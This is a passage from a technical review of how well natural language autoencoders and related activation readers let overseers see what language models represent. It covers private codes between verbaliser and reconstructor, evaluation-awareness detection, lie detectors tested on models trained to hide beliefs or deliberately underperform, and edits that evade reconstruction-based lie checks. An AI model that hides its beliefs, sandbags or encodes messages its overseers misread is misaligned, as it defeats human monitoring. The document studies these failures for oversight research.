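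The proof concerns which NLAs are possible, not which ones training produces. Denamganaï acknowledges that, among trained NLAs, those with higher scores may also give more useful descriptions. The warm start and the penalty for moving away from it should also discourage large changes in meaning. A verbaliser that has learned to write "trademark" for texts about trademarks would be penalised for switching to "copyright". This protects details less well if the warm-started verbaliser already often gets them wrong.

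### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much a real reconstruction depends on specific claims, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstructions were graded with a rescaled similarity score, $\tilde r$. A score of 0 means a reconstruction is no closer to its own activation than to others, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLA scored 0.84 on web text.

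A language model picked out the specific claims in each description. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, left the rest of the description alone and ran the reconstructor again. If $z$ is the original description and $z_{\neg c}$ is the version with claim $c$ changed, the claim counts as grounded when

$$\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. For example, if the score falls from 0.84 to 0.83 when one king's name replaces another, the drop of 0.01 is below every threshold in the study. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

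The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the method misses many claims that matter. In a related check, Dingeto used a topic the activation was known to encode, and the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the claim-flipping test missed the same proportion, the real figure would be about 7.5%, although the two tests used different edits. Changing one mention of a fact would also have little effect if the description repeats that fact elsewhere.

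Grounding is also different from truth. The test shows whether the reconstructor uses a claim, but the reconstructor could use a false claim or ignore a true one.

Most of the score seems to come from the general subject of the text. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected it, but masking their content words lowered it sharply. After correction for guessing, probes trained on the same activations recovered the general meaning with about 18% accuracy and specific facts with about 6%. The activations may therefore lack many of the details in the verbaliser's descriptions, which would explain why the verbaliser makes them up. This also fits the effect of deleting true claims, since deleting a claim can remove some of the theme along with the detail, whereas changing a name leaves the theme in place.

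### Private codes

Web text doesn't come with a list of what each activation contains, so Dingeto also built a small artificial setting where the contents are known. A program wrote stories and marketplace scenes by filling in the blanks in a fixed template. Each activation came from a known point in the text, so Dingeto knew which blanks the model had already read and which were still to come.

NLAs trained in this setting scored between 0.71 and 0.86, and they produced a confident statement about every blank. When a probe could fully recover a blank's content from the activation, the NLA's statement was correct between 44% and 96% of the time, depending on the training run. When a probe could only partly recover it, the statement was correct 15% to 26% of the time. For blanks the model hadn't reached yet, the NLA's statements were no more accurate than chance.

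In all five runs with ordinary training, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. For example, a pair might use "mirror" for scenes set in a garden. For the affected blanks, the share of claims that the reconstructor relied on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a blank that the model hadn't reached, so the activation couldn't have contained the answer. The verbaliser was using that part of the sentence to send the reconstructor other information.

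Dingeto tested whether a second reconstructor, never trained on the verbaliser's output, could also read these codes. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of claims in the coded blanks were grounded, compared with 8 to 23% with the new one. True claims remained grounded with both, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at the task. An overseer hasn't learned the codes either but, unlike the second reconstructor, would probably take the coded word literally.

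These codes are a real example of the problem in Denamganaï's proof, but they arose in tiny models with rigid sentences, so they don't show how common private codes are in NLAs for large models.

### High scores with mostly false descriptions

Zhang and Turner trained an NLA from a deliberately false warm start, and it reached nearly the same FVE as an ordinary one. To see whether its descriptions had become true during training, they ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" rather than "true" if it correctly describes the text, because it might still misdescribe the model's computation.

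| Warm start | FVE after the warm start | FVE after joint training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA's FVE more than doubled, but over 99% of its claims remained implausible. Joint training also reduced the share of plausible claims from the ordinary NLA, while that share stayed roughly constant for the Claude NLAs. The studies used different judges and target models, so the comparison isn't exact. But a much larger share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61. An NLA with a higher FVE therefore isn't necessarily more truthful.

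The post suggests two ways such false text could support a good reconstruction. One is that the few true parts may be enough. Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when told to make everything up. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, it traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages but correctly said that the text ended with "wheat". Earlier work found that the last paragraph of a description, which covers the final token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the other two. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on those last paragraphs alone, it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

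The false claims may instead follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cooking and another about law, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. Both explanations could be true, and in either case an overseer who reads the claims literally will be misled.

Audrey Anurin's 2026 post *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* suggests another reason for high scores. According to Denamganaï's summary, Anurin found that publicly released NLAs mostly summarise their input, with many invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, although the switch lowered FVE by 20 to 60% of the gain from joint training. Much of what the descriptions convey is therefore in ordinary English rather than a private code, but an overseer who has the transcript doesn't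 need a summary of it. Anurin also found that the NLAs' success at revealing behaviours researchers had implanted in a model fell or fluctuated as joint training raised the FVE.

### Choosing the true account

A description full of errors could still help an overseer reject a false account of what the model was doing. Denamganaï tested this with lineups, each containing one true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Denamganaï used 96 with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, and read one activation near the end of each.

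A language model read the transcript and wrote a short true account of its subject, the kind of exchange, what the user did or what the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims to make each false account. In one lineup, the true account said the user was creating a "reality-shifting" adventure, and a false one said "time-traveling". Denamganaï kept a false account only if its new words did not appear in the transcript and a judge who had read the transcript preferred the true account, regardless of which account the judge saw first.

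Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stood in for the overseer. It read the NLA's description and chose the account that the description supported. A lineup's score is the fraction of false accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half. If the judge picks the true account out of nine, the score is 1. If it picks a false one, the true account loses to that one and ties with the other seven, so the score is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Random guessing therefore averages

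$$\tfrac19\times 1+\tfrac89\times\tfrac{3.5}{8}=0.5$$

A judge can beat 0.5 without learning anything from the description, because an edited sentence may sound slightly less natural than the original. Denamganaï measured this advantage by giving the judge a description from a different conversation. The resulting score is the floor, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

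$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so

$$\frac{0.615-0.563}{1-0.563}=\frac{0.052}{0.437}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. If every lineup had contained eight false accounts, these scores would mean that the judge chose correctly about 32% of the time with the right description and 22% with the wrong one. More than half the lineups had fewer, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

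| What the judge read | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of Qwen's activation | Original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Description of Qwen's activation | Reworded | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Reworded | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |

Gemma's descriptions were about twice as useful, with gains of around 25%, but still far less useful than the transcript. The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï had removed false accounts that a judge with the transcript might accept. But a much smaller model that only checks whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript, so the differences between true and false accounts can't have been very subtle.

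The judge did use the descriptions. When Denamganaï added the made-up word "zorblax" to both the description and the true account, the judge's score rose to 0.976. It also did well, with a gain of 73%, when the false accounts came from other conversations. So the descriptions usually showed which conversation the activation came from, but seldom which of two similar claims about it was true. NLA training doesn't require descriptions to distinguish such claims, because the loss compares each reconstruction only with its own activation.

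Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. A linear probe trained to predict an embedding (a numerical summary) of the transcript gained 17% on the original wording and 5% on the rewording. The exact embedding would have gained 81% and 60%, so the probe recovered only a small part of it. A probe built for a particular question might find more. An overseer who reads one description can't tell whether a fact missing from it is also missing from the activation.

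Denamganaï also used the lineups to look for private codes. In this version, a reconstructor turned the description and each account into vectors, and the account with the vector closest to the description's was selected. If the Qwen pair had a private code, Qwen's own reconstructor should have done better on Qwen's descriptions than Gemma's reconstructor, but the two scored almost the same. With Gemma's descriptions and the original wording, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. The advantage reversed when the accounts were reworded, and this remains unexplained. Both NLAs did badly on the lineups, but only the Gemma pair showed signs of a private code, so private codes can't be the main cause of the poor results.

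Other activation readers didn't do much better. With text from the logit lens, the judge gained at most 7%, and with answers from an activation oracle for Gemma, it gained 19%. The oracle was at a disadvantage because Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text" and used a layer it hadn't been trained on.

All of the claims in these lineups are about the transcript, which an overseer can read directly. Denamganaï argues that such claims are the easy case, so failure on them gives no reason to trust descriptions of things that nobody can check. But a description might omit details of the conversation because it uses its limited length to describe what the model is computing, and the lineups can't test this.

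These studies are also small. Denamganaï used one NLA for each of two models, with a single training seed. Dingeto audited the same Qwen NLA, and Zhang and Turner trained theirs for the same 7-billion-parameter model on a fifth of the usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate on themes, which suggests that larger models may produce better descriptions. The relabelling proof applies to models of any size, but the claim-flipping test and the lineups did not include a model as large as Opus 4.6.

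### Training the target model to be readable

One remedy is to make sure that the activation contains the facts an overseer cares about. Dingeto proposes a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which changes the target model rather than the NLA. During the target model's training, simple linear classifiers called heads try to predict chosen facts from its activations. Their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

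$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. Training lowers the total partly by changing the model so that the chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The heads receive the activation directly, with no text description in between where a private code could develop.

In the artificial setting, new probes could then recover the chosen facts perfectly. The model's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means that it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and private codes didn't appear in any run.

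Dingeto next applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with chosen words as the facts. The heads learned to report whether each word was present. To check the result, Dingeto fitted new probes, for which a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Number of chosen words | Weight of the heads | Rise in text-prediction loss | New probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.77 to 0.80 |
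| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 nats | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.010 nats | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 0.14 to 0.20 nats | 0.97 to 0.99 |

With 64 words, the increase in prediction loss is uncertain, ranging from −0.015 to 0.034 nats over three runs. With 512 words, it is substantial, equivalent to giving the correct token 13 to 18% less probability. The first attempt with 512 words failed because the heads could get a low error by always answering "absent". Weighting present and absent words equally fixed this.

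An NLA for the retrained Pythia produced a correct description of the chosen content only 44 to 46% of the time, and an NLA for an ordinary Pythia almost never did. The content was in the retrained model's activation, but it was often missing or wrong in the verbaliser's text. An overseer could still use a probe to check that text. In Dingeto's test, a probe separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it.

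Dingeto also tested the probe against deliberate deception. An adversary edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, and this removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A reconstruction score is therefore a poor way to detect lies when someone is trying to raise it. The RECAP probe still detected the lies with a score of 0.95, while a probe for the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

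RECAP works only for content that researchers choose in advance and can label. They can label whether a text contains a word, but they have no labels for whether a model represents its input as a test. RECAP also changes the target model's weights, so applying it to a finished model requires further training, as Dingeto did with Pythia.

Simpler changes to training didn't work. When Dingeto trained the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions, the activations lost information that probes could previously read. Probes that were not retrained became almost useless within 1,500 further steps of training the target model, although a linear correction that needed no labels restored them.

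### Rewarding more truthful descriptions

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but results on the claim-flipping test did not improve, because the verbaliser had learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a preliminary post ahead of a full paper, reports more success with a different change to the reward.

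Denamganaï proposes to train NLAs on the lineup task itself, in addition to reconstruction. Let $s(c,z)$ be a reader's score for how well description $z$ supports account $c$, where $c_0$ is the true account and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the false ones. A standard loss for such a task is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-s(c_0,z)+\max_k s(c_k,z)\Big)$$

The loss is zero only when the true account outscores the best false one by at least the margin $\gamma$. With a margin of 0.2, a true account scoring 0.6 and a false one scoring 0.5 give a loss of 0.1, while scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give no loss. Unlike the reconstruction score, this loss would change if someone relabelled the descriptions while the reader stayed the same. To reduce it, the verbaliser would have to include details that rule out close alternatives, in words the reader understands. A fixed reader would be safer, because a reader trained along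 with the verbaliser could develop a new private code with it.

Nobody has yet trained an NLA this way, and doing so would lose one of the attractions of NLAs, which is that their training needs no labelled answers. A lineup needs one account known to be true and others known to be false, and researchers can easily produce these only for facts that can be checked against the transcript. A verbaliser trained on these accounts might become more accurate about the conversation, but an overseer would still have to hope, as with an activation oracle, that it also became more accurate about what the model is thinking.

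## How can a reading be tested when no output confirms it?

When researchers get a description of a model as suspecting a test, but the transcript never mentions one, they have no answer to check the description against. They can still test what else should happen if it is right. For example, such descriptions should become less common when the conversation looks more like ordinary use, and changing the state they describe should change what the model does. Researchers can also try to set up cases where they know the answer in advance, by training a particular state into a model or by choosing a task that seems to require one.

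### Making a conversation look more or less like a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether NLA descriptions can detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, when the model doesn't mention it. They couldn't directly observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so they made three changes that should make that belief more or less likely and predicted in which direction the descriptions would change.

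For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader, a language model with fixed instructions, then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. One such description was enough to flag the transcript. It was hard to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task often found in tests. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

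Flagging a transcript on one description out of 50 magnifies rare mentions. If a share $p$ of the descriptions refer to a test, and each does so independently, the chance of a flag is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

which is 39% when $p$ is 1% and 92% when $p$ is 5%. Grading errors grow in the same way, so a grader that wrongly counted 1% of descriptions would flag 39% of ordinary transcripts.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The tests were seven alignment evaluations, which look for misbehaviour, and nine capability evaluations. The real use included sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and a random selection of user conversations. The researchers also added conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, because these look more like alignment tests.

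The method flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations, so the grader's errors on ordinary work must have been rare. The researchers treated about 5% as noise, and the flagged share exceeded that on 10 of the 16 evaluations. The model's own text never mentioned a test on seven of those ten, and mentioned one more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail evaluation. But with only 50 sessions sampled, the true rate for such sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

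The second change was to steer the model. The researchers built steering vectors by comparing activations on a prompt saying the model was being tested with activations on a matched prompt. They added the vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle of the network. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards test awareness raised the flagged share and steering away lowered it. The six included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also examined transcripts from an earlier audit, which had steered the model away from test awareness on nine alignment evaluations. On six of the evaluations, the model showed almost no test awareness even without steering. On the other three, mentions of testing in both the descriptions and the model's own text fell steadily as the steering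 became stronger.

For the third change, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question gave measurements of an unknown compound and listed four possible answers. In the rewritten version, someone has just made the compound in a lab and asks which of four forms it is. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. Several falls were small enough to be noise, and some evaluations started so close to zero that they had little room to fall.

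In the blackmail evaluation, by contrast, the model's own text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. Part of the reason is that the model's remark about a test took up little of a response several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it. But descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test either. This was the only evaluation where the model often stated its suspicion, which made it the best chance to check the descriptions against the text, and they often missed what the model had written.

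Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A flagged share of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The share also depends on how many tokens are sampled, and the choice of 50 was arbitrary. If 1% of descriptions mention a test, sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the chance of a flag from 39% to 63%.

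The study assumes that using real conversations, rewriting prompts and steering all change whether the model believes it is in a test. The first two also change the words in the prompt, so a verbaliser that recovered the gist of the text and then classified it as a test or not would produce the same pattern. Steering is better evidence because the prompt stays the same, but the steering vectors come from prompts about testing, so they may add that topic to an activation without changing the model's belief. The results are good evidence that Opus 4.6's activations often contain information about whether a conversation resembles a test, and that the descriptions can pick it up. To show that the model believes it is in a test, researchers would also need evidence that it acts on this information.

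### Editing a description and steering the model with it

An NLA offers a direct way to look for such effects, because its reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a carrot, where the description at the line break predicted a joke about a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the edited one, the steering vector and the new activation are

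$$\Delta=AR(z')-AR(z),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. The researchers added it at the line break only.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending its second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", about equally often. The researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%, and some endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, but for that model the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyming plan. The replacement may have failed on Opus because most of the plan is at another layer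 or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too rough.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. It used the prompt in which Opus 4.6 reads a formula that rewards even numbers, then gives an even number against the user's request. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the token that ends the formula. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than with a random vector. It still answered with a number every time, so the steering hadn't simply confused it.

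This edit contained no instruction to answer with an odd number, so the researchers take the result as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the formula. However, the behaviour is fragile. The size of the reward in the formula strongly affects how often Opus gives an even number, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak control because it has no meaning to the model. A similar-sized edit to an unrelated claim would have been a stricter control.

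Successful steering doesn't show that the original description was true, because the steering vector depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor. A researcher could write both texts by hand, without reading any activation, and get a vector that works just as well. Successful steering does show that the reconstructor uses roughly the ordinary meanings of words such as "mouse" and "penalty", which is evidence against a private code for those words. It also shows that the model responds to the resulting directions at that position. A closer test of the description would be to apply the same vector at positions where the descriptions don't mention the plan and see whether it has less effect there.

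Interventions are still necessary, because even researchers who build a model themselves can be wrong about which parts it uses. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a model made of specialised modules that share a small workspace, which broadcasts its contents to all of them. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. Zeroing the workspace where the output stage reads it reduced the number of correct answers by 405. The model was using the workspace partly to deliver answers and hardly at all to pass information between modules. An activation reader that perfectly reported the workspace's contents would still have misled an overseer about how the model worked.

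### Running the model again without the hint

A second run without the professor's hint shows how the model answers on its own. Denamganaï used such runs to test whether activation readers could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer.

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from WMDP, a collection about hazardous knowledge. The hints were of four kinds that Chen and colleagues had used, including the professor's opinion. For each case where a hint changed the answer, Denamganaï made a second prompt that attached the same kind of hint to the answer the model had given without a hint. A judge then had to choose between an account saying that the hint drove the answer and one saying that the answer was the model's own. The score was calculated as a gain, in the same way as for the lineups of true and false accounts.

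A judge could score well just by calling the hint the cause whenever it pointed to a wrong option. On Qwen's questions, this shortcut alone produced a gain of 57%. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on a subset where every hint pointed to a wrong option, so the shortcut gained nothing.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score on MMLU (0.5 is guessing) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
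| Probe's score on WMDP | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gain from the NLA's descriptions | At most 8% | At most 8% |
| Gain from the transcript when every hint is wrong | 17% | 4% |
| Descriptions that mention a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |

The probes found information about the hint's effect in both models' activations, but the descriptions left it out. The descriptions covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Qwen's descriptions did not help when a language model judged them. The small gains came from simpler ways of comparing the description with the two accounts. The transcript helped slightly more for Qwen, possibly because a judge that reads the question and the hint can guess how tempting the hint was.

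The descriptions also failed a much easier test, in which the judge had to pick which kind of hint the prompt contained. The transcript states this, and a judge with the transcript was almost always right. The descriptions gave gains of no more than 2% for Qwen and 5% for Gemma. They didn't mention the hint at all, so the fact that they omit its effect isn't due to a special difficulty with facts about processing.

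Text from the logit lens and from an activation oracle for Gemma did no better, with no gain above 5%. But the oracle again received only a generic request. It is designed to answer questions, so asking it whether the hint had changed the answer would have been a fairer test.

The comparison between the probe and the descriptions is also uneven. The probe was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbaliser was not asked about it. Denamganaï also read only the activation just before the answer letter, a position chosen because the probe did best there on Qwen. Descriptions of activations at earlier tokens, such as those in the hint, might have mentioned the distinction. An overseer can conclude that an NLA's description may omit the cause of an answer even when the activation contains information about it, but not that this always happens.

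It is less clear what the probe detected. A second run shows that the hint changed the answer, but the model may not represent that fact. The test left out cases in which the model resisted a hint that disagreed with its first choice, so every such hint in the test changed the answer. A probe that detected only the disagreement could therefore score perfectly. Adding those cases would show whether the probe tracks the hint's effect or only the disagreement.

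Researchers can remove a hint from a prompt, but they can't remove a plan from a model and leave everything else the same.

### Planting the content in advance

If researchers can't remove a plan from a model, they may be able to train one in and compare a reading with what they trained. A model made this way is called a model organism. In 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues made an early set, called "quirky" models, which gave systematically wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and right answers when the name was Alice. They tested whether probes could find the right answer in the activations when the model was giving the wrong one. Later model organisms were trained to hide a secret word, a fact about the user or an objective.

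This strategy assumes that training produced the intended state, not just the intended behaviour. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it might have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. A lie detector that doesn't flag the second or third case is correct, but a researcher who assumes the first case will count this as an error.

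*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage and deception, proposes working rules for saying what a model believes. Under one rule, a model believes a statement if it does well on training text that it could predict well only by taking the statement to be true. This covers both a developer's original training and later training by researchers. Researchers can apply the rule by checking training records, but they still have to show that the model couldn't have done well in some other way, such as by learning a reflex. The paper also calls a falsehood "introspective" if the transcript alone isn't enough to reveal it.

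Cooney and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which did poorly when asked about itself. Earlier results on lie detection are therefore hard to interpret, whether the detectors did well or badly.

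The team then built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type was trained to believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and another to do badly on purpose on maths questions in English. To make them, the researchers wrote instructions for the hidden behaviour, collected responses from a model following those instructions, and trained a copy on the responses with the instructions removed. They kept only test transcripts in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

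Written reasoning could be part of the trained act, since the training responses included it. So the researchers also looked for the belief in new situations that didn't ask about it. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery. French word endings can depend on the speaker's gender, and the model that took the user to be a woman wrote the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". Across such questions, the model organisms assumed the trained gender 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier model organism, trained to believe the user was female, had assumed a male user 23% of the time. A figure below 100% doesn't show that the belief is absent, because the questions made gender relevant without requiring the model to use it. The trained behaviour transferred better in the maths models, which reasoned about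 underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

The team used these models to test three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. The scores are medians of balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie by a prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
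| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The lies in the two columns are also of different kinds, so training may not explain the whole drop. To check, Cooney gave ordinary models the instructions for the gender secret in a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these models, which suggests that training caused its drop. The other two detectors still scored close to chance, so they probably can't detect lies about this kind of secret, whether it comes from training or a prompt.

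A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. Cooney describes the problem as circular. To prove that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers must first detect it, so they can only build tests around beliefs that some existing method can find. The tests therefore leave out beliefs that no method can find, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

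The way researchers plant a belief may also make it unusual. These models learned to imitate a model that was following written instructions, so their internal states may resemble those of a model following a prompt. An objective learned gradually during ordinary training might produce different internal states.

Denamganaï proposes planting a state without training. Researchers would steer the activations towards a particular persona while keeping the transcript fixed, so that the same text accompanies two internal states. A judge who reads only the transcript could only guess between them, so any result better than chance must come from the activations. Researchers would still have to confirm by another method that the steering had produced the intended state, for instance by looking at how the model continues the conversation. They would also have to check that the steered activations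 were similar enough to those the activation reader was trained on.

### Working out the content from the task

Researchers can sometimes infer from a task what a model must have computed. WorkspaceBench, which Camila Blank and colleagues published in 2026, is based on this idea and includes the prompt about element 26. A model that answers "Fe" to that prompt probably represented iron first, so a good activation reader should find "iron" before the answer appears.

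According to Denamganaï, the benchmark's target model is Qwen3.6-27B. Blank and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than 80% of the time without writing out its reasoning. Neither the prompt nor the model's continuation could name the intermediate concept. These conditions stop a reader from copying the concept's name from the text and make it likely that the model did the reasoning internally.

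A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model took the expected route, since it could have memorised the answer. If a reader misses an intermediate step such as "iron", the reader may have failed or the model may not have represented that step. Swapping the supposed step for another, as in the spider-to-ant experiment, could tell these cases apart on questions where the swap changes the answer.

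NLAs recovered much of the expected content. But Blank and colleagues also tested a baseline language model that had no access to the activations. It read only the beginning of the prompt and guessed what the target model might be representing. Denamganaï calls this baseline strong because the researchers had chosen many of the tasks for hidden content that they could infer from the prompt themselves. Finding "iron" is therefore only a minimum requirement for an activation reader.

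The benchmark also counted false claims. A judge marked a reading as containing a hallucination if at least one of its claims was wrong, and nearly every NLA reading was marked. This standard is strict for a long description. If a description makes ten claims and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, then

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

so 89% of descriptions would contain an error even though four claims in five were true. The count shows that an overseer can't accept a whole description as it stands, but not how likely any one claim in it is to be wrong. The claim-by-claim checks on the Opus 4.6 NLA are more useful for that.

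Comparisons on the benchmark also depend on how researchers present each method's results. Blank and colleagues applied the logit lens at many layers and had a language model summarise the resulting word lists as concepts. This made the logit lens much more competitive with methods that write full sentences. Some of an NLA's apparent advantage may therefore come from its output already being in prose.

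### When two methods agree

Researchers often support a reading by showing that a second method gives the same result. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two methods would make the same mistakes. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model suspects it is being tested. Two activation readers each report suspicion 60% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't.

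| Report | Probability that the model suspects a test |
|---|---|
| One reader reports a suspicion | 0.40 |
| Both do, and they err independently | 0.80 |
| Both do, and each repeats half of the other's false alarms | 0.44 |
| Both do, and they always give the same report | 0.40 |

In the third row, the readers' false alarms overlap, but the readers are still independent when the model suspects a test. That overlap alone removes most of the benefit of a second reader.

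Different activation readers can easily make the same errors. An NLA's verbaliser and an activation oracle usually both start as copies of the target model, so they share background knowledge and habits of inference. If a conversation contains the word "blackmail", both might infer from it that the conversation is a test, and a probe trained to separate tests from real use might respond to the same word. All three would then agree without having detected any suspicion in the target model that it was being tested.

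Sparse autoencoders are less similar to NLAs, since they split activations into components without using a language model to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two and generally found strong agreement, but they note that agreement is hard to measure because descriptions often make more specific claims than a feature can support. A feature related to deception would fit a claim that the model is deceiving the user, but it would fit a claim that the user asked about deception equally well. The same descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and this kind of agreement can't distinguish a true claim from a false one on the same theme.

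In one case, researchers used a second method to test a more specific claim. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that they influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92.

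The graph supports the claim about an early calculation. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. That interpretation is based on where the references appeared, and the graph doesn't confirm it. An overseer should therefore check which claims in a description a second method supports, because evidence for one claim doesn't confirm the others.

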